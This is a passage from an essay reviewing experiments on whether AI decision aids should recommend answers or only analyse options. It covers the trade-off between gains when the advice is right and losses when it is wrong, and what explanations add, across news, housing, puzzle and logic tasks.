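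Ma and colleagues plotted the accuracies without printing the values, so their paper shows which role did better but not by how many points.

With the 90% model, overall accuracy was clearly higher with the Recommender than with the Analyzer. With the 65% model, it was higher with the Analyzer, but that difference could be due to chance. This establishes that recommendations are better when the model is good, but only suggests that analysis is better when the model is poor.

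The errors people made when the advice was wrong are stronger evidence against recommending. With the 65% model, participants made significantly more of these errors with the Recommender than with the Analyzer (p < .001). The researchers call this measure "over-reliance", but it counts every wrong final answer, including those that people would have given anyway. Because the researchers assigned participants to the roles at random, a difference between the groups should still mostly reflect a difference in how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy.

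The experiment therefore found a larger gain from recommendations with one model and a larger fall with the other. The trade-off requires both to occur with the same model, which the experiment did not clearly show. This may be because the 90% model was wrong on only two news items, which gives about 46 wrong-advice decisions for each role, compared with about 160 for the 65% model. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a larger fall with the 90% model.

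Ma and colleagues also divided the decisions by whether the participant's first answer and the model's answer were right. When the 65% model was wrong, participants did better with the Analyzer or the Devil's Advocate than with the Recommender, whether their own first answer was right or wrong. When both are wrong, a recommendation can confirm the person's mistake, a harm that the trauma experiment could not measure. When the 90% model was wrong, the Devil's Advocate helped participants keep their correct first answers. The researchers did not test any of these differences statistically because the groups were too small.

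### A poor aid and a good aid's mistake

A hospital can test a model, find that it is wrong on 35% of cases, and decline to buy it. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases may be well worth having, but it will still sometimes give wrong advice, and neither the hospital nor the clinician knows in advance when. The routine-failure trade-off is about the errors that remain in a useful model like this.

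Comparing the 90% and 65% models does not isolate that problem. As in the earlier worked example, changing how often errors occur can reverse the ranking of two aids even if people respond to each error in the same way. In the news experiment, participants also knew that the weaker model was right only 65% of the time, so they had good reason to distrust it. People working alone got about 80% right, so participants would have done better to ignore the model. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that aids less than about 70% to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid.

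In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted more correct advice from the more reliable aid but rejected wrong advice about equally often from both aids. The similar rejection rates might seem surprising, because Pharmer and colleagues summarise research showing that people rely more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants.

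The older military experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found almost the reverse of the news experiment. Wrong decision advice was clearly more harmful than wrong information with the more reliable aids, but not with the less reliable ones. The experiments may disagree because the 90% news model made few errors. The news participants also answered alone first, which could have protected them from a model they trusted.

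Ma and colleagues suggest switching roles case by case, so that the software recommends an answer when the model is confident and only analyses the options when it isn't. This would help if low confidence reliably identified the wrong answers. Xu and colleagues found that a language model's confidence was similarly distributed across its right and wrong answers. Software that switches roles would therefore still recommend some wrong answers.

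### Evidence without the answer

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran a larger comparison, in which 302 online participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and a model's assessment of how strongly each feature supported a price band. This "weight of evidence" is

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price band) / P(feature | other price bands)]

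A positive value means the feature is more common among houses in that band than among other houses, so it counts in favour of the band, while a negative value counts against it.

One group saw the model's predicted band and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which band it referred to. The third group saw the evidence for all three bands and no prediction. The model was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

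| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |

Showing the prediction increased the gain from a correct model by 6.6 points, but it also made people 20.6 points more likely to give the model's wrong answer. Both differences, taken between the first and last columns, are statistically significant. Everyone judged the same houses, so the missing unaided baseline doesn't affect the comparison. This is better evidence for the trade-off than the news experiment because one model produced both effects.

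The extra fall in accuracy may be smaller than 20.6 points, because someone who avoided the model's wrong band could still have chosen the other wrong one. If everyone who avoided it chose correctly, showing the prediction would improve overall accuracy as long as the model was wrong on fewer than about 24% of houses. If only half of them did, that limit would rise to about 39%. Both figures assume that people would react the same way to a model that was wrong less often than this one.

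The middle column shows a drawback of simply removing the answer. These participants agreed with the model when it was wrong about as often as those who saw the evidence for every band, but they made much less use of it when it was right. In a follow-up experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their choices. Those who couldn't tell which band the evidence referred to often ignored it and relied on the features of the house.

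Withholding a recommendation does little to protect people when the analysis clearly points to one wrong answer. For one house in the follow-up, the correct band was "high", but there was strong evidence against it, while all the evidence about "medium" supported it. Everyone who saw the evidence about all three bands chose "medium".

Unlike Le and colleagues, Benk and Miller (2026) included an unaided group in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. Some people worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from an AI that was 70% accurate, evidence without a recommendation, or a combination of the two. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than those working alone, while people who saw only the evidence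 needed about the same amount.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". The term is a little strong, because people working alone were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold. They did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so a larger gain from right ones and a larger loss from wrong ones could have cancelled out in the totals. The experiment is therefore not evidence against the trade-off.

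*Can Less Be More?*, a 2025 workshop paper by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, tested the effect of wrong output on 11 physicians and 10 medical students assessing broken forearms in children. One simulated system recommended a diagnosis and treatment, while the other gave feedback on users' own ideas and let them compare several. The output was wrong in 3 of the 12 cases.

On the cases the AI got wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the less automated system, and the physicians slightly better. If this held up, it would be an important exception to the trade-off, because beginners would need the recommendation even when it may be wrong. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = .21), and the experiment didn't measure how either group did without AI. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect, because a note to its table of results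 reverses the meaning of the plus and minus signs used in the text. The experiment is too small and unclear to change the conclusions from the larger studies.

### The same answer with more explanation

Aids that recommend the same answer can show different amounts of information with it. If the extra information does more of a person's reasoning for them, the trade-off implies that their performance will improve more when the advice is right and fall more when it is wrong. The fall could be smaller if the information makes the answer easier to check, as some of the chest X-ray results with location marks suggested.

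Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with logic questions and with visual puzzles, in which people choose which of eight pictures completes a pattern. The researchers assigned 100 university students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and another saw only an AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap, or the probability of each option. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

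Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right answer, which Cohen and colleagues call the recovery rate, ranged from 16.2% with written explanations to 37.5% with probabilities. These differences between formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities and heatmaps came from DCNet, a model trained on this kind of puzzle. The researchers chose each group's puzzles so that its AI would be wrong on four, so the wrong-advice puzzles could differ between groups. The puzzles were also difficult. Unaided accuracy was about 25%, so wrong advice could lower it by at most about 25 points.

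An earlier experiment with 27 students did keep the puzzle and the AI's answer constant. Students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The explanation made them more confident overall but no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software had made some of the decisions. They took the answers from the group that saw probabilities and replaced the student's answer with the AI's choice whenever the AI's top probability was more than ten points above the next. This raised accuracy from 75.8% to 95.0% where the AI was right, and lowered it from 37.5% to 31.2% where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. Automating more of the decision therefore increased both the gain from right advice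 and the harm from wrong advice, as the trade-off predicts. The calculation used only 20 students' existing answers, and students might answer differently if they knew that software would overrule some of their answers.

The result was different for logic questions taken from the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predicted answers for every group and was again wrong on four questions.

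| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the right answer when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

No group answered without the AI, so the baseline is unknown. All groups had the same questions and AI answers, though, so the baseline cancels out when they are compared. Adding explanations to the AI's answers increased the gain from right answers by about 27 points and reduced the fall from wrong ones by 20. Contrary to the trade-off, students who saw more of the AI's output did better in both cases.

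The improvement in overall accuracy is convincing, but the evidence for better recovery from wrong advice is weaker than it looks. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying error. The percentages imply that when the AI was wrong, students decided correctly in 38 of 80 cases with its explanations and 22 of 80 with its answer alone, so even with the explanations they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. A rough test that compares all four groups and treats the decisions as independent gives p = .07.

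Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions because both are verbal, whereas people have to translate words back into shapes to use them on a visual puzzle. The prompts may be another reason. The researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice for each puzzle, but for the logic questions they asked ChatGPT to describe every answer option and how it related to the argument. The logic explanations were therefore closer to a Recommender and an Analyzer combined, and could have helped students see why another option was better.

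Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the expected trade-off when explanations accompanied a yes-or-no verdict. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In one round of 20 examples, participants worked without AI. In the other rounds, they saw GPT-4's verdict by itself, with highlighted words, with written reasoning, or with both. The verdict was wrong on four examples in each round. The published averages imply the following gains and falls.

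| Shown to participants | Gain | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 7 points | 18 points |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 9 points | 20 points |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 10 points | 25 points |
| Verdict, highlighted words and written reasoning | 12 points | 25 points |

Written reasoning significantly increased errors when the advice was wrong (p = .004), while highlighting had no clear effect. The examples that GPT-4 misjudged were also hard for people, who working alone got about 47% of them right, compared with 76% of the others. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. The verdicts were right four times as often as they were wrong, so the larger gain in accuracy from right verdicts made up for the larger fall from wrong ones.

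Two other studies also found no sign that explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the predictions, mostly the wrong ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly improved decisions overall, but people corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them. The data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

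The logic questions are thus the exception, and a plausible reason is that every option was explained. A test of this would need to show some people an argument for the AI's answer alone and others an equally long discussion of all the options, with the same questions and the same wrong answers for both groups.
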